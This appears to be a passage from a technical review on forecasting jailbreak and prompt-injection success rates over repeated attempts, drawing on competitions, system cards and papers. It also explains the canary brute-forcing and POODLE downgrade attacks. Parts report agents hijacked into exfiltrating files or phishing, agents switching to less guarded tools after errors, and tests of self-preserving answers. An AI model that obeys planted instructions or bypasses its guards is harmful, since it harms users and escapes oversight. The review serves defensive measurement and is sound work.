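| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

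Across these six cases, each scored separately by two judges, SABER's average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. SABER's largest error was about six points, and its predictions were more often too low than too high. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the random changes would succeed on 95% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. For Jailbreak-R1 on the same model, it predicted 382 attempts, and the measured number was 320.

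A Beta distribution clearly failed a statistical test of fit in two of the twelve cases and was marginal in a third, though the forecasts for these cases were still fairly close. A more serious limit is that every attack in the experiment worked well. The lowest ASR@1,000 was 72%, so we can learn little from the results about models that attackers rarely break. The distribution also can't be fitted if 100 attempts produce no success on any request.

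Even the measurements on which a prediction is based are unreliable when successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues ran their disguised prompt twice against Gemma-2-9B with the SAGE defence, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The prompt succeeded at least once on 15 requests in one run and eight in the other, although the success rate per attempt was about 0.2% both times.

### Why a weaker attack can overtake a stronger one

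ADV-LLM beats random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt but has fallen behind by 15 attempts, and the distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted explain why. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, so the average p, α/(α + β), is about 27%, compared with about 15% for the random changes. But ADV-LLM also has almost no chance of success on more of the requests. The fits put p below 0.1% for about 26% of requests under ADV-LLM, compared with 11% under the random changes.

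ADV-LLM therefore breaks its easy requests quickly and then makes slow progress. To halve the share of unbroken requests at large N, an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or about 76 times as many with ADV-LLM and 6.5 times with the random changes. The random changes also led at 1,000 attempts under the second judge, 88.6% to 72.2%, so the reversal does not depend on one judge's errors.

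A developer who forecast only the attack with the best single-attempt result would predict an ASR@1,000 of about 74%, even though a simpler attack reaches 93%. It is safer to forecast several attacks and report the highest forecast at each N.

### Forecasts to 10,000 attempts

Biroli tested a longer extrapolation, fitting his barrier model to 100 altered versions of each request and predicting what share of requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 for a Beta fit like SABER's. If the true share were 1%, a forecast off by a factor of 1.9 would be about 0.5% or 1.9%.

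The advantage was larger with the stricter HarmBench judge, where Biroli's errors were below 10%, compared with 55% and 72% for the Beta fit. His model also did better than the Beta fit when he fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half. One of these forecasts was still wrong by a factor of almost three, because one or two very hard requests determined the result in each half.

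But Biroli drew 300 completions from each of the 100 altered versions, or 30,000 outputs per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts, so the test does not show that his method would save much work. The test is good evidence for the shape of his curve, but SABER is the better-tested choice for a developer who can draw only 100 outputs per request.

### The riskiest query in a large deployment

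These forecasts concern repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests. A developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different queries users send will produce a dangerous output. OpenAI simulates typical use to estimate how often models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

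In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such predictions using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour. This can reveal some risk even if an ordinary test produced no harmful outputs. They then convert each p to −log(−log p), fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend it to rarer queries.

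Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The line is equivalent to a power law,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c).

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of about 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of about 10^(−4). The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its earlier size. If each tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by the same factor, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

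In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. A model had written the queries to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method that Jones and colleagues used.

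These errors mostly involve very small probabilities, because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term from the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

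They also predicted whether system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was five percentage points. This test is closer to ordinary use, since nobody wrote the system prompts to cause bad behaviour.

Some queries appear only about once per million in ordinary use. If such a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output each time it is sent, that one appearance will probably do no harm. An attacker who finds the query can send it 300 times and has about a 95% chance of getting the harmful output at least once. To assess this risk, a developer would have to forecast how likely the riskiest query is to produce a harmful output, then account for how many times an attacker could repeat it.

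The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker needs one particular answer. Under the distribution Feng's team fitted for random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, 20 attempts at one randomly chosen request have about a 60% chance of at least one success. The chance is 96% if the attacker picks a new request at random for each attempt and accepts any harmful answer.

### Changes in the requests, the judge or the attack

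All these forecasts depend on the small test resembling what comes later. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the extreme-value method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tried.

A rare kind of prompt can cause this error. If one prompt in 1,000 provokes bad replies, a test with 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 2,050 prompts has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores from a test without such prompts would not predict their effect. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial tests, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 14 and 60.

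*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports success in modelling the risk of unseen queries. But its deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as its evaluation set, so the result provides little evidence about rare kinds of query that appear only at much larger scales.

Forecasts for a fixed list of requests have the same weakness. SABER's average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points when Feng's team fitted it to 40 of the 159 requests, but those 40 were sampled from the same list. The mix of topics may matter more. With one judge, Biroli found that the typical p on HarmBench ranged from about 2% to 7% across request categories, although the differences were not statistically significant with stricter labels.

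Changing the judge can shift the measured success rate by more than the forecasting error. After 1,000 random letter changes per request on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER predicted both rates to within about one percentage point, so a forecast may match a judge's verdicts even if those verdicts are wrong about harm.

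A new attack is the hardest change to allow for, because the attacker chooses it. Suppose 100 attempts suggest that p is 0.1% for some request, which gives a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. If the attacker then finds a wording with a p of 5%, 90 more attempts give a 99% chance. Hughes's team saw a similar effect when they added a fixed jailbreak text to their altered requests, which cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than 95%. No one could have forecast this reduction from tests of the original attack.

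The fitting method can also fail on a new attack. Zhang and colleagues fitted a variant of SABER to the results of their disguised prompt against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted curve gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, but the measured figure was 67%. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, lower than the share of requests already broken after 100. They concluded that a single Beta curve could not describe a mix of requests that broke very often and a long tail that rarely did. Their fitting procedure differed from Feng's, so this is not a direct test of SABER. Still, it is easy to check whether a fit reproduces its own data, and they were right to discard the forecast when this one didn't.

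Tests of defences suggest that adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best fixed attack on each defence and 41.8% for the best attack that adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Even a forecast based on an automated adaptive attack could be too low, because on a selected set of cases automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively always succeeded.

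Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their assumptions, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. A developer can still use such forecasts to compare two versions of a model under the same attack or to decide which attacks deserve a longer test. A forecast from a fixed attack is closer to a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, provided the judge's false alarms have not inflated it.

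## Repeated hijacking attempts against AI agents

An attempt to hijack an agent succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's planted instructions. A program can often check this from the agent's actions, for example whether it sent a file to the attacker's address. False alarms are therefore less of a problem than in jailbreak experiments, where a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

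In January 2025, CAISI published a test of how much repeated attempts help a hijacker. The test used AgentDojo, software from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and comes across planted text containing malicious instructions. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks.

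CAISI tried to make the agent perform five malicious tasks: send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious script, send a stranger a login code, email phishing links to everyone the user was meeting that day, or steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

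If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of one failing all 25 attempts would be less than one in a billion (0.43^25). Some attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance of success. An attack that fails 25 times in a row probably has a chance below about 11% per attempt, and it could be zero.

CAISI found that success rates changed by very different amounts across tasks. We would expect this even if attempts were independent. Over 25 independent attempts, an attack with a single-attempt success rate of 90% can gain only 10 percentage points, and one with a rate of 0.1% rises only to 2.5%. The gain is largest for an attack with a rate of about 12.5%, which rises to 96.5%.

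The same malicious task can also be easy in one setting and impossible in another. If a planted instruction always works when the user asks for a summary of their emails and never works otherwise, trying it 25 times in each setting does not raise its success rate.

CAISI repeated the same attacks unchanged in this test. In a separate test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others. Success rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The two tests used different tasks, so the gains from repeating and rewriting attacks are not strictly comparable, but a hijacker whose text keeps failing would probably do better to rewrite it than to resend it.

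### The Gray Swan competitions

The largest sets of hijacking attempts come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with support from government institutes and AI developers. In the 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. Zou, Lin and colleagues then collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models (*Security challenges in AI agent deployment*). Nearly all of the agents engaged in most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

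These queries were much stronger than a typical competition entry because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The finding therefore applies to attackers who start with a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would need more attempts.

The second competition covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer's screen and mouse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of them successful, by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants could see the conversation they were inserting text into, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could use feedback to adapt their attempts. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, every model was hijacked at least once.

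An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the success conditions in about 53% of those, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but its reply met the conditions in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it took that action in about 2% of attempts. The 2% rate is more relevant for an attacker who needs only one file and doesn't mind being noticed later.

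Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% across the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore fail thousands of times on a strong model, without those attempts appearing in the logs of a company that uses a weaker one, and then succeed against that company on the first or second attempt.

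### Successes per attempt and ASR@N

The competition's success rates are successes divided by attempts, so a model's rate can be very low even if attackers eventually succeed on every behaviour and ASR@N reaches 100%.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit the chat for judging only if it looked promising. They held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 of them. The success rate is 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues count each chat as an attempt, which is the better choice because an attack that was never submitted is still a failed attempt.

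The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate per attempt can differ from ASR@N. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on 37 behaviours, or about 324 per behaviour. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 behaviours. They actually broke 13, compared with all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on Opus 4.5 were concentrated on fewer behaviours than this calculation predicts, either because the others were harder or because participants gave up on them and spent their time elsewhere. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell which.

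Dziemian and colleagues also found that the number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is consistent with the slowing growth of ASR@N in jailbreak experiments, because ASR@N counts each broken target only once. In the competition, a participant who broke the same behaviour ten times with slightly different texts added ten successes to the total.

The success rates also depend on the participants' skill. They average the work of experts and beginners, and a small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the results. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because real attackers know less about their targets. That claim is too strong, since an expert with the same information would do better than the average.

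### Developers' results by number of attempts

Some AI developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found such figures only in Anthropic's card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but not how success changed over repeated attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models.

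Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks over 200 attempts at each goal. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. Shade succeeded at least once on 10% of the goals. If attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, that figure would have been 45%.

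In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Shade never succeeded when Opus 4.6 was working as a coding agent, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

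The percentages for 200 attempts are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for this test in a later card. If so, the attacker broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them, so the whole drop is three scenarios. The 17.8% cannot be a share of 14 scenarios, so it is probably an average over all attempts. If the attacker improved over those attempts, its first attempt succeeded less than 17.8% of the time.

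Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports tests of several kinds of attack. The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which grew out of the Gray Swan competitions, has 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios. Each attempt uses one of these attacks, and the attacks don't adapt to the model's responses. In the coding test, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, so its attacks were tailored to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, Shade was trained directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people who look for security weaknesses, with ten attempts per scenario.

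The table compares these results with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate per attempt. All the Claude results are with extended thinking, and only the third row includes extra safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, by formula | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45.2% | 10.0% |
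| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

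The formula gives too high a figure in every row, as it does for jailbreaks when some targets are much harder than others. The two tests of Opus 5 with 200 attempts show how much uneven difficulty can matter. Attacks on the coding agent and the computer-use agent had almost the same success rate per attempt, 0.56% and 0.54%. But the successful attacks on the coding agent were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while those on the computer-use agent were all in one scenario of 14, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded.

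The measured rate for Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark is slightly below the formula's prediction because success is rare and N is only 15. The shortfall comes from repeated successes on the same target, which are uncommon when N × p is far below 1. The effect is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in the same comparison. Its success rate is 3.1% per attempt, so a series of 15 attempts contains 0.465 successes on average. Only 20% of the series contained any, so those that did must have averaged about 2.3.

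A lower success rate per attempt also doesn't guarantee better protection against a persistent attacker. In the computer-use test in the Opus 4.6 card, 41.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios in both cases. Similarly, single attempts succeeded 28.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, but 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios on both models.

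### How much a zero proves

Opus 4.5 with extended thinking also had a perfect result in its original computer-use test, where none of Shade's attacks succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, because the old one could no longer be used to tell good models apart. The new attacker succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

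The first attacker's failures are therefore weak evidence of how a better one would do. An attacker that fails in all 200 attempts may be facing a secure model, or it may not have tried the right attack. Either explanation could account for the zero for Opus 4.6 as a coding agent. Two later models did worse in the Opus 5 card's coding test, where Shade broke 23 of 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5, both with extended thinking. The table for that test doesn't include Opus 4.6, so we can't tell whether the models had become weaker or the attacker stronger, although the computer-use results make a stronger attacker plausible.

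The same caution applies to the best result in the Opus 5 card. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The number of scenarios leaves some doubt, because if 2% of all similar scenarios were breakable within ten attempts, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about 7% of the time. The bigger uncertainty is whether someone who studied auto mode for a week could find an attack that the prepared ones missed. Earlier Claude cards included a bug bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

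### The newest models

Fixed benchmarks suggest that the leading models have become much harder to hijack. On the IPI benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder reports 2.8% for Fable 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and 43.9% for Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so this difference probably didn't favor Claude. However, Anthropic helped build the benchmark, along with other developers.

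Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the first replacement's system card, reports that resistance to planted instructions improved again. Anthropic released the second replacement, Fable 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a single score from OpenAI for its GPT-6 generation. If that score means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, the success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if the attack always worked on a few targets and never on the rest, to 94.6%, if every target were equally hard. To narrow this range, a developer would have to publish results for at least one larger number of attempts.

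The security company PromptArmor claims that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its claim is plausible because older benchmarks no longer find many. Anthropic retired the ART benchmark for this reason. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, the attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview on ART was only 4.8% after 100 attempts. The summary gives both 0.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, those rates would rise to 9.5% or 45% after 100, both well above the measured figure.

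### Nominal and distinct attempts

The formula overstates success partly because targets differ and partly because many of the attempts may be nearly the same attack. For example, an attacker might make 200 attempts on an agent just by rewording the claim that the user has already approved a payment.

Suppose any given technique has a 5% chance of working on a particular target. If it works, each wording of it succeeds half the time, and if it doesn't, no wording succeeds. The success rate per attempt is 2.5% however the attacker divides 100 attempts among techniques, but the chance of at least one success depends heavily on that division.

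| Techniques tried | Wordings of each | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 63.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 5.0% |

With five techniques, the 100 attempts are about as effective as ten independent ones. The arithmetic is the same as in Biroli's distinction between altering a request and resampling one version of it, with techniques in place of versions.

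Automated attackers do seem to repeat themselves in this way. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B, across 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

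The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one of the collections, and tested both with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The difference is small, and so is the set of tasks, which were all chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

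The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because once a tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections of attacks gained little further variety after an early point in training. The researchers' alternative sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding a new one.

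Human attackers repeat themselves too. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the competition data, but a text with one changed word still counted as new. When they grouped successful attacks by similarity, the largest group contained 63 versions of a single template, all written by one participant. The template worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and nine of the models. Because the 63 successes share one idea, counting successes exaggerates how many different weaknesses the participants found. But for an attacker, one such template is more useful than many original attacks that each work on a single target.

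It is hard to tell from published figures how much of a shortfall comes from repeated techniques and how much from hard targets. The Opus 5 card gives the number of attempts in each scenario but not the number of techniques. The 13 computer-use scenarios where all 200 attempts failed might be difficult, or the attempts might all have relied on a few ideas that Opus 5 recognises. A new technique will probably fail too if the scenarios are difficult, but if the earlier attempts were too similar, it could succeed in many of the scenarios at once, as the stronger attacker did with Opus 4.5.

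A tester could find out whether success depends mostly on the scenario or the technique by labelling each attempt with its technique and recording results for every combination of the two. If the scenario mattered most, techniques would tend to fail in the same scenarios. If the technique mattered most, each new one would break some scenarios that earlier ones had not. In either case, the tester should report the number of techniques next to N, because 200 attempts with 50 techniques are a much harder test than 200 with two.

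### One planted text, many agents

Most of these tests give an attacker many attempts at one target. Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that real attackers seldom get that many, because they don't know how the target is set up and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. That is reasonable for an attack on one company. But Anthropic also notes in the card that text on a public web page can hijack any agent that reads it, so an attacker can get many attempts by planting one text and waiting for agents to read it.

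If 10,000 people's agents read the attacker's page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect 20 victims. The expected number is N × p, where N is the number of agents and p is the attack's average success rate. It stays the same even if the attempts are correlated or some agents are more vulnerable than others. The success rate per attempt is therefore the right measure for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are.

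Clustering does change how the damage is distributed. Suppose half of the agents run on one product and half on another, and the page's text works 0.4% of the time on the first and never on the second. The average is still 20 victims, but all of them use the first product. If the attacker copies a new text that works on half of that product's users, there could be 2,500 victims before anyone sees a second version of the attack.

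## Systems whose own restarts and retries served an attacker

Attackers could exploit automatic restarts and retries long before AI agents existed. Security researchers documented two cases in 2014, one in servers and the other in web browsers. Engineers had added the restarts and retries to handle benign faults, but in both cases an attacker could combine them with a separate flaw to steal secrets.

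### Guessing a secret one piece at a time

A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries, ten for each dial. More generally, if a secret has k pieces, each with m possible values, an attacker needs up to m^k guesses when the whole secret must be right at once, but at most k × m when each piece can be checked separately.

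In *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues used this effect against servers that restart after a crash. Server programs such as Apache and nginx pass requests to worker processes and replace any worker that crashes, to keep the site up. The attack needs a bug that lets an outsider send more data than the worker has room for and so overwrite neighbouring memory. Many programs defend against this by placing a secret random number, called a canary, in front of the data an attacker would most like to change. If the canary has changed, the worker shuts down before the attacker can take control.

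On 64-bit Linux, the canary has eight bytes. The first is always zero, which leaves seven unknown bytes with 256 possible values each, or 256^7 (about 72 quadrillion) possible canaries. That is far too many to try, but an attacker can overwrite just one unknown byte at a time. The worker crashes unless the guessed value is right, so the attacker finds the byte within 256 tries and moves on to the next. All seven take at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses.

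This works because the server creates each new worker by copying a parent process, including its canary. The table shows the average number of guesses the attacker needs, depending on whether the canary changes and what the attacker can learn.

| Canary after a crash | Attacker can check each byte | Attacker can check only all seven together |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | about 900 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
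| Changes | 7.2 × 10^16 | 7.2 × 10^16 |

If the canary changes after every crash, one wrong guess makes all the bytes found so far useless. The attacker then needs seven right guesses in a row, which takes about as many tries as guessing the whole canary at once. Feedback on each byte therefore helps only if the canary stays the same after a crash. Without that feedback, an unchanged canary only halves the average number of tries, because the attacker can rule out values that have failed.

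Operating systems also load programs at random memory addresses, and Bittau and colleagues found these addresses in the same way. On 64-bit Linux, this took 640 requests on average, compared with about 134 million for guessing a whole address at once. Their automated tool took control of three test servers, each in under 4,000 requests and within 20 minutes. A colleague had written one of these servers, and they had never seen its code. They tried the attack only on a simple type of memory bug, and it can fail if a site spreads requests over several machines.

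Bittau and colleagues recommend giving every new worker fresh secrets after a crash. Windows already did this for canaries because it has no equivalent way of copying a process. A server could also wait before restarting a worker, but with a 30-second delay, the researchers' shortest attack, which needs about 1,000 requests, would still take only eight hours. An attacker could finish that overnight on a small site, and anyone able to crash the server could use the delays to keep it offline.

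### Failures that lead to a weaker protocol

When a browser opens a secure connection, it normally agrees with the server on the newest encryption protocol they both support. They authenticate this choice so that nobody on the network can alter it. Some old servers, however, failed when a browser offered a newer version. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) explains that many browsers responded to a failed connection by retrying with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0. According to Google's blog post announcing the flaw, *This POODLE bites* (2014), SSL 3.0 was almost 18 years old, but nearly all browsers still supported it.

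An attacker who controls the network, such as someone running a café's wifi, can exploit this by breaking connections. The browser treats each break as a sign of an old server and offers an older version of the protocol. The attacker keeps breaking connections until the browser offers SSL 3.0.

SSL 3.0 has a flaw in how it checks messages. An attacker can alter an encrypted request so that the server accepts it about once in 256 tries, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie that keeps the user logged in. The attacker can make the victim's browser send as many requests as the attack needs. Revealing a 16-byte cookie would take about 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests on average.

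An attacker learns less from a failure in POODLE than in the attack on canaries. Someone guessing a canary byte can try each value once, so 256 tries are always enough. In POODLE, the attacker can't choose which value a request will test, so every request has the same 1-in-256 chance, and a byte has a 37% chance of still being unknown after 256 requests. The requests needed for each byte still add up instead of multiplying, because each success settles one byte for good. Recovered bytes stay useful because the cookie the attacker wants doesn't change, even though each new connection uses a new encryption key.

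Disabling SSL 3.0 stops the attack, but in 2014 that would have cut off users of some old systems. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardizes a milder remedy. A browser that retries with an older version of the protocol adds a marker to show that the connection is a fallback. If the server supports a newer version, it refuses the connection because the fallback was unnecessary. A server that supports nothing newer ignores the marker and connects as before.

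The server doesn't need to determine whether an attacker or a bad network caused the failure, because in both cases the browser should go back to its newest version. Moeller and Langley's marker protects a connection only if both sides use it. The standard lets browsers leave it out while a new version is still causing problems, because a weaker connection may then be better than none. But it strongly recommends the marker for any fallback to SSL 3.0. A later standard, RFC 8996, retired two old versions of TLS, the successor to SSL, and made the marker obsolete.

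### Agents that keep working

The planted text in *LoopTrap* can keep an agent working because the agent usually decides for itself whether its task is finished. It makes this decision with the same model and context it uses to read web pages and documents.

The researchers built agents on eight models and gave them 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools. They wrote ten kinds of planted text, adapted each to every task and ran each combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. They measured the effect by dividing the number of steps the agent took with the planted text by the number it took without it.

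On average, the planted text multiplied the number of steps agents took by 2.33, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o mini. Agents were harder to mislead when they could check their answers. One kind of text multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. In a few combinations of text and model, the agent finished slightly sooner than usual.

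The LoopTrap tool adapts to its target. It first runs the agent eight times on trivial questions, four times with planted text and four without, to find which kinds of text affect it. It then writes text for the particular task and learns from its successes and failures. This raised the average to 3.57 times as many steps and 3.93 times as many tokens, with a maximum of 25 times as many steps. The researchers simulated the agents' tools, which kept dead links and login pages from distorting the counts. A real service might cut off the longest runs.

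These figures measure how many extra steps the agent takes. The attacker in *LoopTrap* doesn't try to steal data or make the agent do anything harmful, and *LoopTrap* did not test whether longer runs make hijacking more likely. They might, if the agent also reads a hijacking instruction at every step. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of obeying that instruction at each step, the chance of a hijack is 9.6% over ten steps, about 30% over 3.57 times as many, and 92% over 25 times as many.

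The independence assumption is doubtful here, because an agent that has ignored an instruction several times may well keep ignoring it. If so, the extra steps add little risk unless they lead the agent to new hostile pages. The operator pays for the extra steps even if the agent can't be hijacked.

### Fallbacks in Claude Code

Researchers have also shown that attackers can exploit how an agent responds to an error. The published cases are demonstrations on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no real victims.

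Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that Claude Code responded to an error by switching to a less guarded tool and ran an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. The agent sometimes chose that tool even without an error. An outside evaluation for Anthropic had found no successful attacks on the same setup in ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. According to Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026), Anthropic told Rehberger that the agent was working as designed.

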